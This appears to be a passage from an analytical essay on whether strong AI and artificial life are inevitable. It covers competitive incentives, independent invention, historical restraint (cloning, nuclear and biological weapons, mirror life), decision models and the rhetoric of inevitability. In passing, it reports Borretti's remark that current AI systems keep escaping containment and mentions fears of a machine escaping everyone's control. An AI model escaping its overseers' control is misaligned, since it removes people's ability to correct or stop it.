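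Their argument about motive starts with two ways to clean a room. A person can use a better vacuum cleaner, but still has to be there. A robot can do the whole job, so a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone's help. They conclude that machines that replace workers should outcompete machines that assist them in nearly every job, and that a country that refused to replace its workers with machines would fall far behind.

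*On Inevitability* replies that people would not share in the wealth of an economy run by machines far more intelligent than they are, and might not survive it. That may be a good reason not to build the machines, but it does little to weaken the motive to build them. A company needs only to expect a profit over the next few years, which it can do even if the final result is bad for everybody, including its shareholders.

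Rivalry between states adds a military motive. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Miles Brundage warns that competition is driving AI developers to cut corners. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, so nuclear-armed rivals could still destroy whichever country had the best AI. If he is right, coming second would be less dangerous than governments think, and they have less reason to race. But governments act on their beliefs even when those are wrong, so one country can start racing when its rival is not. Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian in July 2025 that the atomic bomb of 1945 was an unlikely outcome that owed much to a mistaken belief that Germany was ahead.

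### Inventions made more than once

If several people are close to the same invention, stopping one of them hardly matters. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the same patent office. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

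William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 cases of independent discovery in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025). But these lists don't show how common independent discovery is, because they leave out everything that only one person invented. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews attempts to measure the rate and concludes that it is relatively high for ideas that people know will be big, and lower for the rest. Human-level AI is clearly one of the big ideas, so this evidence favours Mechanize's view.

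The coincidences show that no particular inventor was necessary. Hall and Héroult both worked in countries that allowed them to smelt aluminium and rewarded them for it, and if both countries had forbidden it, both men would have had to stop. Their near-tie is therefore evidence only about what happened under the choices people actually made.

Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that developed separately. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and the number zero, as the Spanish did. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago answers that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago objects that people can push carts themselves. If he is right, a society can know of a useful device for centuries and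 leave it unused. But the example also helps his opponents, because the Aztecs could not go on without wheels, horses or steel once a rival that had all three arrived.

*Are technologies inevitable* takes a position between the two, arguing that policy can greatly affect when technologies arrive, in what order and in what form, but that the major ones probably arrive eventually. This supports only the weakest sense of inevitability, which sets no deadline.

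### How the essay handles exceptions

Two obvious exceptions are nuclear power, which many countries restrict, and human cloning, which nobody has carried out. Barnett and colleagues say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They end with a narrower claim than they began with, that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

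Drago calls this claim unfalsifiable, because a defender can always say that whatever people left unbuilt was not advantageous enough. It would be testable if someone estimated a technology's advantage before knowing whether people would build it. For machines that could do every job, a very high estimate seems fair. But few past technologies would have had an equally high one, so the narrower claim that people build such technologies rests on a small sample, mainly nuclear weapons.

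The essay's other examples are the printing press, British textile machinery and encryption software. In each case the authorities tried to contain something that already existed and was easy to copy. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery from the 1770s to 1843, but in 1789 a young mill manager, Samuel Slater, emigrated to America having memorized the designs. These cases are good evidence that knowledge leaks after a first success, but much weaker evidence that the first success was unpreventable, because nobody had tried to prevent it.

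Erdil and Besiroglu were more cautious in an earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). It also describes England's failure to keep its industrial technologies at home, and concludes that regulation might delay AI's economic impact, but that there is no compelling reason to be confident the delay would last several decades. That doubt is reasonable, but the later essay goes further and claims outright that restraint would not last.

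Other critics of the essay argue that small groups and chance events have an enormous influence at a few moments, and that over centuries such moments should cause possible histories to diverge rather than converge. On 26 September 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Had he reported an attack, his superiors might have launched missiles in response. *Human agency at stake* objects that this argument comes close to explaining history by the will and wisdom of individuals.

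The objection is fair for inventions. Petrov's decision mattered so much because nobody could have reversed a nuclear war, whereas someone else can take up an inventor's abandoned work the following year. But small groups do affect when a technology arrives. Drago points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return, and that Google published the design behind today's language models though secrecy would have been more profitable. With different choices, AI might well have reached its present state years later. Whether a few people can prevent a technology or only delay it depends on how many others could build it.

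### The chance that someone builds

Suppose that *n* companies or governments could build something, and that each will do so with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them abstain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Possible builders | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 10% |
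| 50 | over 99.9% | 92% | 39% |

If ten builders each have a 20 per cent chance of going ahead, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 89 per cent. The claim that nobody can stop everyone rests on this arithmetic. To reduce the overall chance to 10 per cent, each builder's chance would have to fall to about 1 per cent.

The calculation depends heavily on independence, which a shared supplier, law or treaty would break. Suppose there is an even chance of a treaty that stops all ten, and that without it each builds with probability 0.4. Each one's overall probability is still 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But the chance that somebody builds is now

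0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 0.50

or 50 per cent instead of 89. Adding more builders cannot raise it any further, because half the time the treaty stops them all.

Dependence between companies can also raise the chance that somebody builds. When one company withdraws, its customers and engineers may move to a competitor, which then has more reason to continue. In an extreme case, the market has room for exactly two of the ten companies, and any two may fill it. Each company still has a 20 per cent chance of building, yet somebody builds every time. People who say that someone else will do it anyway have this situation in mind. With ten builders at 20 per cent each, the chance that at least one builds could be anywhere between 20 and 100 per cent, depending on how their decisions affect one another or share common causes.

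### When the most optimistic builder decides

One builder among many might go ahead for reasons other than profit and rivalry. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to people who all want what is best for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues model N agents who each estimate the value of a project and act if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value, V\*, plus an independent random error. If the project is harmful, with V\* = −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an agent wrongly approves it whenever the error exceeds 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four agents (1 − 0.841⁴) and 82 per cent with ten. The group's average estimate may be quite accurate, but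 the project goes ahead if even one agent's estimate is positive. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

One example is the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction of unprecedented power. At first he decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he changed his mind and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project.

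Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when several people can each launch a project alone, they should share their evidence or require a higher estimate of the project's value before acting. If good and bad projects are equally common, and their true values vary about as much as the errors in estimating them, one of two such people should act only when the estimate exceeds 0.54, and one of four only when it exceeds 1. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their case for conformity. Many valuable discoveries came from people who ignored the majority. The curse is most worrying where a single mistake is irreversible, as it would be with an organism that spread in the wild.

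AI companies resemble the agents in the model in some ways. Several say they are building AI for everyone's benefit, but they disagree about the risk, so the most optimistic company sets the pace. However, they read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and the true figures would be lower than those from the formula.

The curse also affects attempts at restraint. If a treaty needs ten states to sign, and each independently has a 0.2 probability of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is again 89 per cent. Restraint is easier to arrange if only a few need to consent.

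### Few companies, fewer factories

*On Inevitability* argues that frontier AI is in that position and asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" It counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Only the United States and China are in the race. The count of two companies is too low, since Google's latest model scores close to the leaders on some tests, but even half a dozen would be few.

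The physical equipment is even more concentrated. Peter Barnett (2026), not the Barnett of Mechanize, notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced of those machines. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. These are shared suppliers in the sense of the calculation above, so a decision by two or three governments could affect every company at once.

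This refutes the claim that nobody could stop all the builders today, provided the governments concerned agreed to do it. They might not agree. *On Inevitability* considers AI companies too politically weak to resist regulation, whereas Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes an alliance of technology companies, investors and government agencies that can influence legislators, and a US administration that regards AI as vital to military dominance. The governments best placed to stop the work are also those that expect to gain most from it. A connection between builders lowers the risk only if someone uses it to stop them, and a government could also use it to speed them all up.

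### Open models and falling costs

The concentration might not last, because a trained model's weights are a file that can be copied. According to Peter Barnett, the weights of the largest models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train may run on a few. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted, so a model is much harder to control once it exists.

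Training costs are also falling. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. An ability that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 140 of the same chips after six years if the requirement fell threefold each year, or 28 after two years if it fell sixtyfold. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 chips, and that the final run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Methods of training across many small sites are also improving, which could let a group do without a large, conspicuous data centre.

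However, falling costs mainly help followers sooner reach abilities that somebody already has. The first developer to reach a new level still needs the most computing. If the leading companies stopped, the rest would catch up and then have to pay for the next advance themselves, with fewer published results to copy. The concentration argument is therefore good for now but weakens each year that research continues. Barnett thinks governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it, because nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much or, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

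### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Historical cases also directly test the premise about stopping. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas finds a surprising number of cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built strategically promising technologies, though many at the time thought them inevitable. According to Jedlička, the historian Alex Roland compares a military technology to an open door that people can choose whether to go through.

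Giving up a technology counts as restraint only if the people who would have built it stood to gain. Engineers who abandon a machine because it costs too much are not showing restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, at $10¹² to $10¹³ a year by the middle of the century, which would make it one of the largest temptations ever resisted. But as with Farmer and Belin's shorter people, most of the benefit would go to the rest of the world, while a country that cooled the planet would pay for it and be blamed for every drought.

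The cases below differ in who could build, how much they stood to gain and what held them back.

| Technology | Who could build it | Incentive | Main restraint | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Many laboratories and clinics | Weak | Medical danger, disgust, national bans | About 30 years so far |
| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Weak, perhaps growing | Scientific norms, then criminal law | Broke in 2018, then recovered |
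| Nuclear weapons | A few dozen industrial states | Strong | Alliances, treaty, inspections | Decades in most states, but nine have the bomb |
| Biological weapons | Any state with good microbiologists | Moderate | A treaty without inspections | The Soviet Union broke it almost at once |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Weak | Scientists' warning, some funders' refusal | Since 2024 |

### Cloned and edited children

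Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell in 1996, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. In 2018 a Chinese team reported two cloned monkeys, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Anyone who tried this with people would therefore have to expect many failed pregnancies. Many countries ban reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal law against it, but nobody there or anywhere else is known to have cloned a person.

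Hardly anyone wants a clone badly enough to accept those risks, since ordinary fertility treatment gives most couples what they are looking for. Barnett and colleagues are right that a cloned child would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Cloning shows that a technology can go unused for a generation when the reward is small and slow. But it is a poor guide to AI, which a company can start selling as soon as it is ready.

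Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, trying to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child was born the next year. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He was still the only person known to have carried out heritable genome editing when The Guardian published Lovely's article in 2025.

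Restraint failed here in the way we would expect from the calculation for many independent builders. The average scientist was very unlikely to try it, but it took only one. The aftermath is more encouraging, because the state could find and punish him, and others who might have followed saw what happened to him. The damage was also limited to three children. For AI, the comparison is least reassuring when a model has been released, because a court could imprison whoever published the weights but could not recall the copies.

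### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Sweden and Switzerland pursued the bomb and gave it up, Sweden more than half a century ago. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Some states decided that a bomb would make them a target, and others relied on an ally's protection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added inspections, which work because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make.

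Of all these cases, nuclear weapons most resemble frontier AI. The incentive to build them was strong, relatively few actors had the means, and inspectors could track the material they needed, as they might track advanced chips. But AI chips have far more civilian uses than weapons-grade uranium, and each improved model brings in money to develop the next, whereas a half-finished bomb earns nothing.

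Non-proliferation limited how many states got the bomb, but the claim of inevitability is that somebody will build the technology, and five states had already built the bomb by 1968. Having nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five greatly reduces most nuclear dangers. But if a single machine could escape everyone's control, as some people fear, limiting the number of builders to nine would not be enough.

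Governments briefly considered stopping the nuclear arms race near its start. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international authority in control of all dangerous atomic work. The Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn from the plan's failure. Ambitious proposals can become politically possible for a short time after a new technology appears, but rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An American proposal to freeze AI at today's level would have the same weakness.

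### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them developing anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

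The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, and the work was easy to disguise because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but the Soviets had no way to check.

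This failure is a serious warning for any agreement about AI. A large data centre is harder to hide than a fermenter, because it needs as much electricity as a town, but nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside, including at military sites. Peter Barnett regards this as a major obstacle, though he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mistrust. The Soviet Union agreed to those inspections even though it had cheated on the biological weapons treaty.

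### Mirror life

The newest case concerns artificial life itself. Many biological molecules are "handed", like gloves. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) explains that DNA and RNA are right-handed and proteins are left-handed. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in mirror-image form, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of them. Immune systems, predators and most medicines evolved or were designed to act on the natural forms, so they might not work against a mirror bacterium, and it could spread with little to stop it.

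In December 2024 an international group of scientists set out this danger in the journal *Science*. Several of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, including the first author, Kate Adamala, who later announced SpudCell. According to slides from the National Academies, the group advised that nobody should create mirror bacteria, given current understanding, but that work on mirror molecules for medicine and on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. They also wanted to discuss how to govern the technologies that lead up to a mirror cell. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the group did not believe anyone was still trying to make one.

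Meetings followed in 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Washington. Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has refused to fund the creation of mirror organisms, and that John Glass, who helped to make the minimal cell, has called for laws against making them. In 2026 the US National Academies published the proceedings of their workshop as *Mirror Image Biology*, and RAND produced its strategy in July.

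Scientists still disagree about which research on mirror life should stop. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post, cites a commentary in *Nature* by Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes, on whether research in mirror-image molecular biology should stop. A mirror ribosome would be very useful for making long-lasting drugs, but it is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. Scientists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they called for a pause in recombinant DNA research. They agreed to resume it under strict guidelines at the Asilomar conference in 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). That moratorium gave them time to write rules for the work, whereas the 2024 group advised against making a mirror cell at all.

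Mirror life shows that researchers can abandon a goal they had been pursuing while it is still years away. They gave up little, however, because they expect most of the medical benefit to come from mirror molecules, which they can still make. An AI company has no such easy substitute if its dangerous product is also its profitable one. But mirror life will be harder to control than AI in one respect, because its builders would not need a data centre or chips from a single factory. RAND considers secrecy infeasible because the materials are available worldwide and the expertise is spread across many countries. RAND recommends working with China from the start, since a ban agreed only among allies could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid.

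So far the restraint has meant giving up almost nothing, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2025 that some scientists thought it was more than ten years away. SpudCell is made of ordinary, non-mirror molecules, but each missing part that researchers add to its successors will also show them how to build the mirror version.

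## How a belief in inevitability shapes the decision to build

Anyone deciding whether to build artificial life or strong AI, here meaning human-level AI, has to forecast what other people will do. Those who believe the technology is inevitable will expect someone else to build it if they don't. The scientists who gave up on mirror bacteria did not assume this. If they had, they might have carried on, because making the first mirror cell in their own secure laboratory could have seemed better than leaving it to a stranger.

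Critics of the argument for inevitability start from the point that believing a technology is inevitable can help to make it true. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse has no effect on the moon, but a prediction about what engineers will build reaches the engineers, their investors and the governments that might stop them. They can then take it into account when deciding whether the technology should be built.

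People use the claim that artificial life and strong AI are inevitable as a prediction, as an excuse and as a means of persuasion. An executive who tells a parliament that nobody can stop AI may be using it in all three ways. Evidence on chemistry, computing and competition bears on whether the prediction is right. People use the claim as an excuse when they answer objections to their work with "if we do not build it, someone else will". This is the replaceability argument, and it can fail to justify the work even if someone else would do it. As persuasion, the claim may attract an investor who wants to back the winner, or discourage a legislator from proposing a ban, whether or not it is true.

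### A decision with one rival

Suppose a company with one rival is deciding whether to build a powerful machine. Its directors score each outcome by how good it would be for everyone. They give a score of 100 if nobody builds the machine and 0 if they abstain and the rival builds it. If their own company builds it, they give a score of 40, because the machine is dangerous but they would be careful.

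Let *q* be the chance that the rival builds if the company abstains. Abstaining is then worth

*q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × 100 = 100(1 − *q*)

Building is better only if 40 is more than 100(1 − *q*), which means that *q* has to exceed 0.6.

| Chance that the rival builds (*q*) | Value of abstaining | Value of building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 40 | Abstain |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | Abstain |
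| 0.6 | 40 | 40 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 30 | 40 | Build |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 | Build |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | Build |

Directors who call the machine inevitable set *q* to 1, which multiplies the value of the best of the three outcomes, the one in which nobody builds, by zero. This removes that outcome from the calculation without anyone having to argue against it. *On Inevitability* warns that fixing a probability at 100 per cent distorts people's thinking, and this is one way that can happen. If the outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 100, abstaining would be worth 100 at *q* = 0.9, and the directors should abstain. At *q* = 1, abstaining would still be worth nothing.

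Directors can also go wrong by using the wrong probability. They need the chance that the rival builds if their company abstains, and they can't get this from a forecast of the present course. They may see the rival hiring engineers and buying chips, and put the chance at 0.7, but that rival expects the company to build too. If it is racing partly out of fear of being second, abstaining might lower *q* from 0.7 to 0.5. Abstaining would then be worth 50 instead of 30, and the right answer would change from building to abstaining. Abstaining could also raise *q*, if the company's customers and engineers moved to the rival.

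### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

The example assumes that the company's machine would be much better for the world than the rival's. To see how much depends on this, let N be the value if nobody builds, B the value if the company does, and R the value if only the rival does. As long as N is the largest, building is better when

*q* > (N − B) / (N − R)

With R = 0, the threshold is 60/100, or 0.6, as before. If the rival's machine would be worth 30, the threshold rises to 60/70, or about 0.86. If it would be worth 40, the same as the company's, building is never the better choice, even if the rival is certain to build.

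The replaceability argument holds only if someone else would build the machine and the result would be worse than if we built it. People who use the argument usually state the first claim and leave the second implied. At most one company can be the most careful, though several may believe they are.

President Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American offensive biological weapons programme shows why the second claim matters. The Soviet Union went on to build an enormous programme, so *q* turned out to be 1. But the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germ weapons would have added little. If B was hardly better than R, abstaining was reasonable even though the Soviet Union did not abstain.

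Fernando Borretti's *On Inevitability* could have used this point against its opponents. Borretti thinks that machines far more intelligent than people would ruin everyone, including whoever built them. If so, B and R are equally bad, and no value of *q* justifies building. He mostly argues that such machines are not inevitable, but on his own view of the consequences, inevitability would not excuse building them. An executive who disagrees has to defend the claim that a careful builder would get a better result.

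Some philosophers doubt that such a calculation can settle what a person should do. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it with more zeal. Judged by results alone, George should accept. Williams thought this left out something important, that George himself would be doing work that went against his deepest commitments. Most people reason similarly in ordinary life, and would not excuse a thief because another thief was about to rob the same house.

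Whether someone else would take the job still matters to George, because it affects how much good his refusal would do. It is less clear that being replaceable can make him blameless if he accepts. The results should presumably count for more when a government is choosing a policy for millions of people than when one chemist is choosing a career.

### From "eventually" to "now"

People can also misuse a forecast that has no date. Borretti describes an argument that we should build superintelligent AI today because some other intelligence will probably have overtaken humans in a million years. He grants that the premise may be true, but points out that nobody treats the certainty of dying someday as a reason to die today.

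The argument fails because it compares building now with never building, which its own premise rules out, instead of with building later. Suppose the rival in the example is certain to build the machine if the company abstains, but would take ten years longer, and researchers would use those years to make it safer. If this raised the value of the rival's machine from 0 to 50, abstaining would be worth 50, compared with 40 for building now. The company should then abstain, even though the machine is inevitable.

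Reasons for building soon can be good ones. A machine that cures diseases would save more lives if it arrived ten years earlier. People might also adjust better to a series of weak machines than to the sudden arrival of a strong one. These reasons depend on what happens before the machine would otherwise arrive, and they would be just as good if it were not inevitable. Inevitability supports building now only when combined with a claim about who builds first or the harm delay would do.

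According to *On Inevitability*, people in different jobs draw different conclusions from the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. Executives conclude that they must build it first and build it well, even while their current systems keep escaping containment. National-security officials conclude that they must win a race against China. People who work on AI safety conclude that they must find a way to make it safe in time, without asking whether a way exists. Borretti admits that this last response is probably rational for someone who holds the belief, because if the only alternative to solving an apparently impossible problem is death, it makes sense to question whether it is impossible.

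Borretti's main example is mass unemployment. If machines did every job better than people, governments could tax the machines and pay everyone an income. But a government that no longer needed its citizens' work might stop caring about them, and AI surveillance could make revolt hopeless. Believers in inevitability propose new laws and institutions to prevent this. Borretti answers that the problem "has no solution" except not building the machines.

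By claiming "has no solution", he does what he warns against, because he also sets a probability at 100 per cent and leaves out the outcome in which the institutions work. Norway's government gets a large share of its revenue from oil and remains democratic, although its citizens still work and the country was a democracy before it found the oil. That is weak evidence, but it is enough to keep the chance that the institutions work above zero.

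He also overstates how widely safety researchers share the belief in inevitability. He cites Nate Soares as someone who thinks superintelligence is both inevitable and desirable, quoting him on the benefits of one that does what people want. But in 2025 Soares co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international halt.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

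Suppose that the rival faces the same decision as the company, with the same values. Each will build if it thinks the other's chance of building is above 60 per cent. If both trust a forecast that puts this chance at 50 per cent, neither builds. If the forecast is 70 per cent, both build. The 20-point difference in the forecast changes the outcome from no machines to two, even though the companies, the technology and the value of each outcome are the same.

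In 1948 Robert Merton, the sociologist who counted independent discoveries, named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money.

Game theorists call a decision like the companies' a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, but either can catch a hare alone, so each waits only if he trusts the other to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building even if it is sure the other will abstain, so trust alone would not stop them. Borretti calls "if we don't do it, China will" a prisoner's dilemma argument. He replies that China can understand the danger as well as anyone, and that neither country gains by destroying itself. If he is right about the danger, the two governments are not in a prisoner's dilemma, since neither would want to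 build alone. But each would have to believe in the danger and believe that the other did too.

A prediction can also help make itself come true. Sociologists of technology have found that promising a technology attracts money, skilled people and legitimacy, which make success more likely. A well-known example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Chip manufacturers used the forecast to plan, and each aimed to be ready by the time it expected the others to be. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies the research on technological promises to AI companies.

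Fisher and Severini think that if strong AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They trace this belief to Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast, which gave the desire for competitive advantage as one reason to expect superhuman machines. They write that the rewards for being first look so large that states and companies that believe the forecast will do anything to get there.

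But a prophecy can fulfil itself only when belief can supply what is missing. Belief and money cannot make an impossible thing possible or provide a method that nobody has discovered. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to produce general advances in AI. Fear of Japanese competition and hopes of new weapons helped to drive it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, describes the programme as a failure even by its own goals.

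Some predictions help prevent what they describe. President Kennedy warned about the spread of nuclear weapons to argue for preventing it, and governments then negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Forecasts of dangerous AI can speed up its development or help prevent it, because a reader who learns that human-level machines are likely within ten years may decide to invest in them or to campaign against them.

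### A useful forecast can still be true

Defenders of the prediction that somebody will build strong AI can fairly reply that it is not false just because it helps companies raise money. An umbrella seller has a motive to forecast rain, but the forecast may still be right. Critics who have explained why executives make the prediction still have to show that it is wrong. The speaker's interest is a reason to check the evidence and to give little weight to unsupported assurances.

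Underestimating a real rival is as much a mistake as inventing one. If *q* is 0.9 but the directors think it is 0.3 and abstain, their expected value is 10, when building would have given them 40. If *q* is 0.3 but they think it is 0.9 and build, their expected value is 40, when abstaining would have given them 70. In this example, each mistake lowers the expected value by 30 points.

Governments have misjudged their rivals in both directions, overestimating Germany's atomic bomb project and underestimating the Soviet germ-weapons programme. Borretti's argument that China can see the danger too shows that cooperation is possible, which is enough to reject *q* = 1 but not to show that *q* is below 0.6. That would require evidence about what China's government and companies are doing.

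A self-fulfilling forecast is harder to assess, because it may be true only while people believe it. A depositor who hears that everyone is withdrawing money from a sound bank is right to withdraw hers too. A government guarantee of deposits might help, because it changes what she can expect the others to do, but telling her that the panic is irrational will not. Two companies in a stag hunt are in a similar position. Each has a reason to look for ways to make abstaining believable, rather than simply deciding to trust its rival more.

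### Inevitability in the Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) provides some evidence of how people in power use the claim of inevitability. It examines six hearings on AI, with 15 hours of testimony, that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages of the transcripts into themes and found three recurring ideas: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead it.

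William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone could read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Dally's reason is a good one for software that already exists, but it applies much less to machines that nobody has built yet, because they may need large numbers of chips, which can't be sent electronically.

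Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the experts' call for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. He was right that a pause wouldn't happen, but he was one of the people who could have proposed one, so he was partly predicting his own behaviour.

Leach goes too far in concluding that the belief led Blumenthal to think that legislation to slow AI, or to shape it in any meaningful way, would not happen. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework for a law that would require companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. The belief seems to have led Blumenthal to rule out stopping AI, but not regulating it.

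A stronger criticism in the study is that industry witnesses said both that AI was coming whatever Congress did and that heavy rules would stall innovation. The two claims are consistent if AI will be developed somewhere in the world regardless, but heavy rules could end the American lead. Dally did speak of preserving that lead, but on this reading the testimony is a replaceability argument for a whole country, and it needs the further premise that the world would be worse off if another country led.

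The study is one researcher's interpretation of selected quotations. It does not count how often witnesses called AI inevitable or how often they disagreed. At least two of them, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. Russell told the senators that human-level AI might be worth $14 quadrillion, which he called a huge magnet pulling people forward, so he recognized the strength of the incentive and still supported a pause. The paper gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Leach says the industry supplied ten of them, which is a majority of 16 but slightly less than half of 21.

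### Inevitability in executives' essays

Barkett compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He argues that both present AGI as the next step in a history that was already heading there, a technique he calls "teleological naturalization". Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then describes a path to the Intelligence Age. He sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked", which Barkett calls a passive construction. The clause is active, but Barkett is right that it leaves out everyone who chose to fund the work.

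As a result, in Barkett's account, the essays leave out other futures entirely. Neither argues against developing AI more slowly or under different institutions. Omitting these alternatives without refuting them is the verbal equivalent of setting *q* to 1.

Barkett's claim that both essays treat AGI as inevitable is less secure. Altman writes that the path is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", and anything that needs human will can presumably fail without it. The main passage Barkett quotes from Amodei is about democracy and the rule of law, which Amodei says humanity was heading towards "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Other essays by Altman and Amodei support the claim better. Altman described the coming changes as "unstoppable" in a 2021 essay that Fisher and Severini quote, and Amodei called the period ahead "inevitable" in his 2026 essay.

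Barkett also treats Amodei's warnings against grandiosity as a way of making grand predictions more believable. This interpretation is hard to test because it counts both confidence and modesty as signs of the same strategy. He does suggest checking whether an author's doubts narrow the claims that follow, and he thinks Amodei's do not. But Amodei spends part of the essay on things that would limit even a very intelligent machine, such as slow experiments and a lack of data, and this does narrow some of his claims.

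Barkett says that two essays cannot show whether readers were persuaded, and that he isn't claiming Altman and Amodei are wrong about the future. He partly accepts the simpler explanation that talk of inevitability keeps share values up and regulators away, but thinks companies in this position would be drawn to such language anyway.

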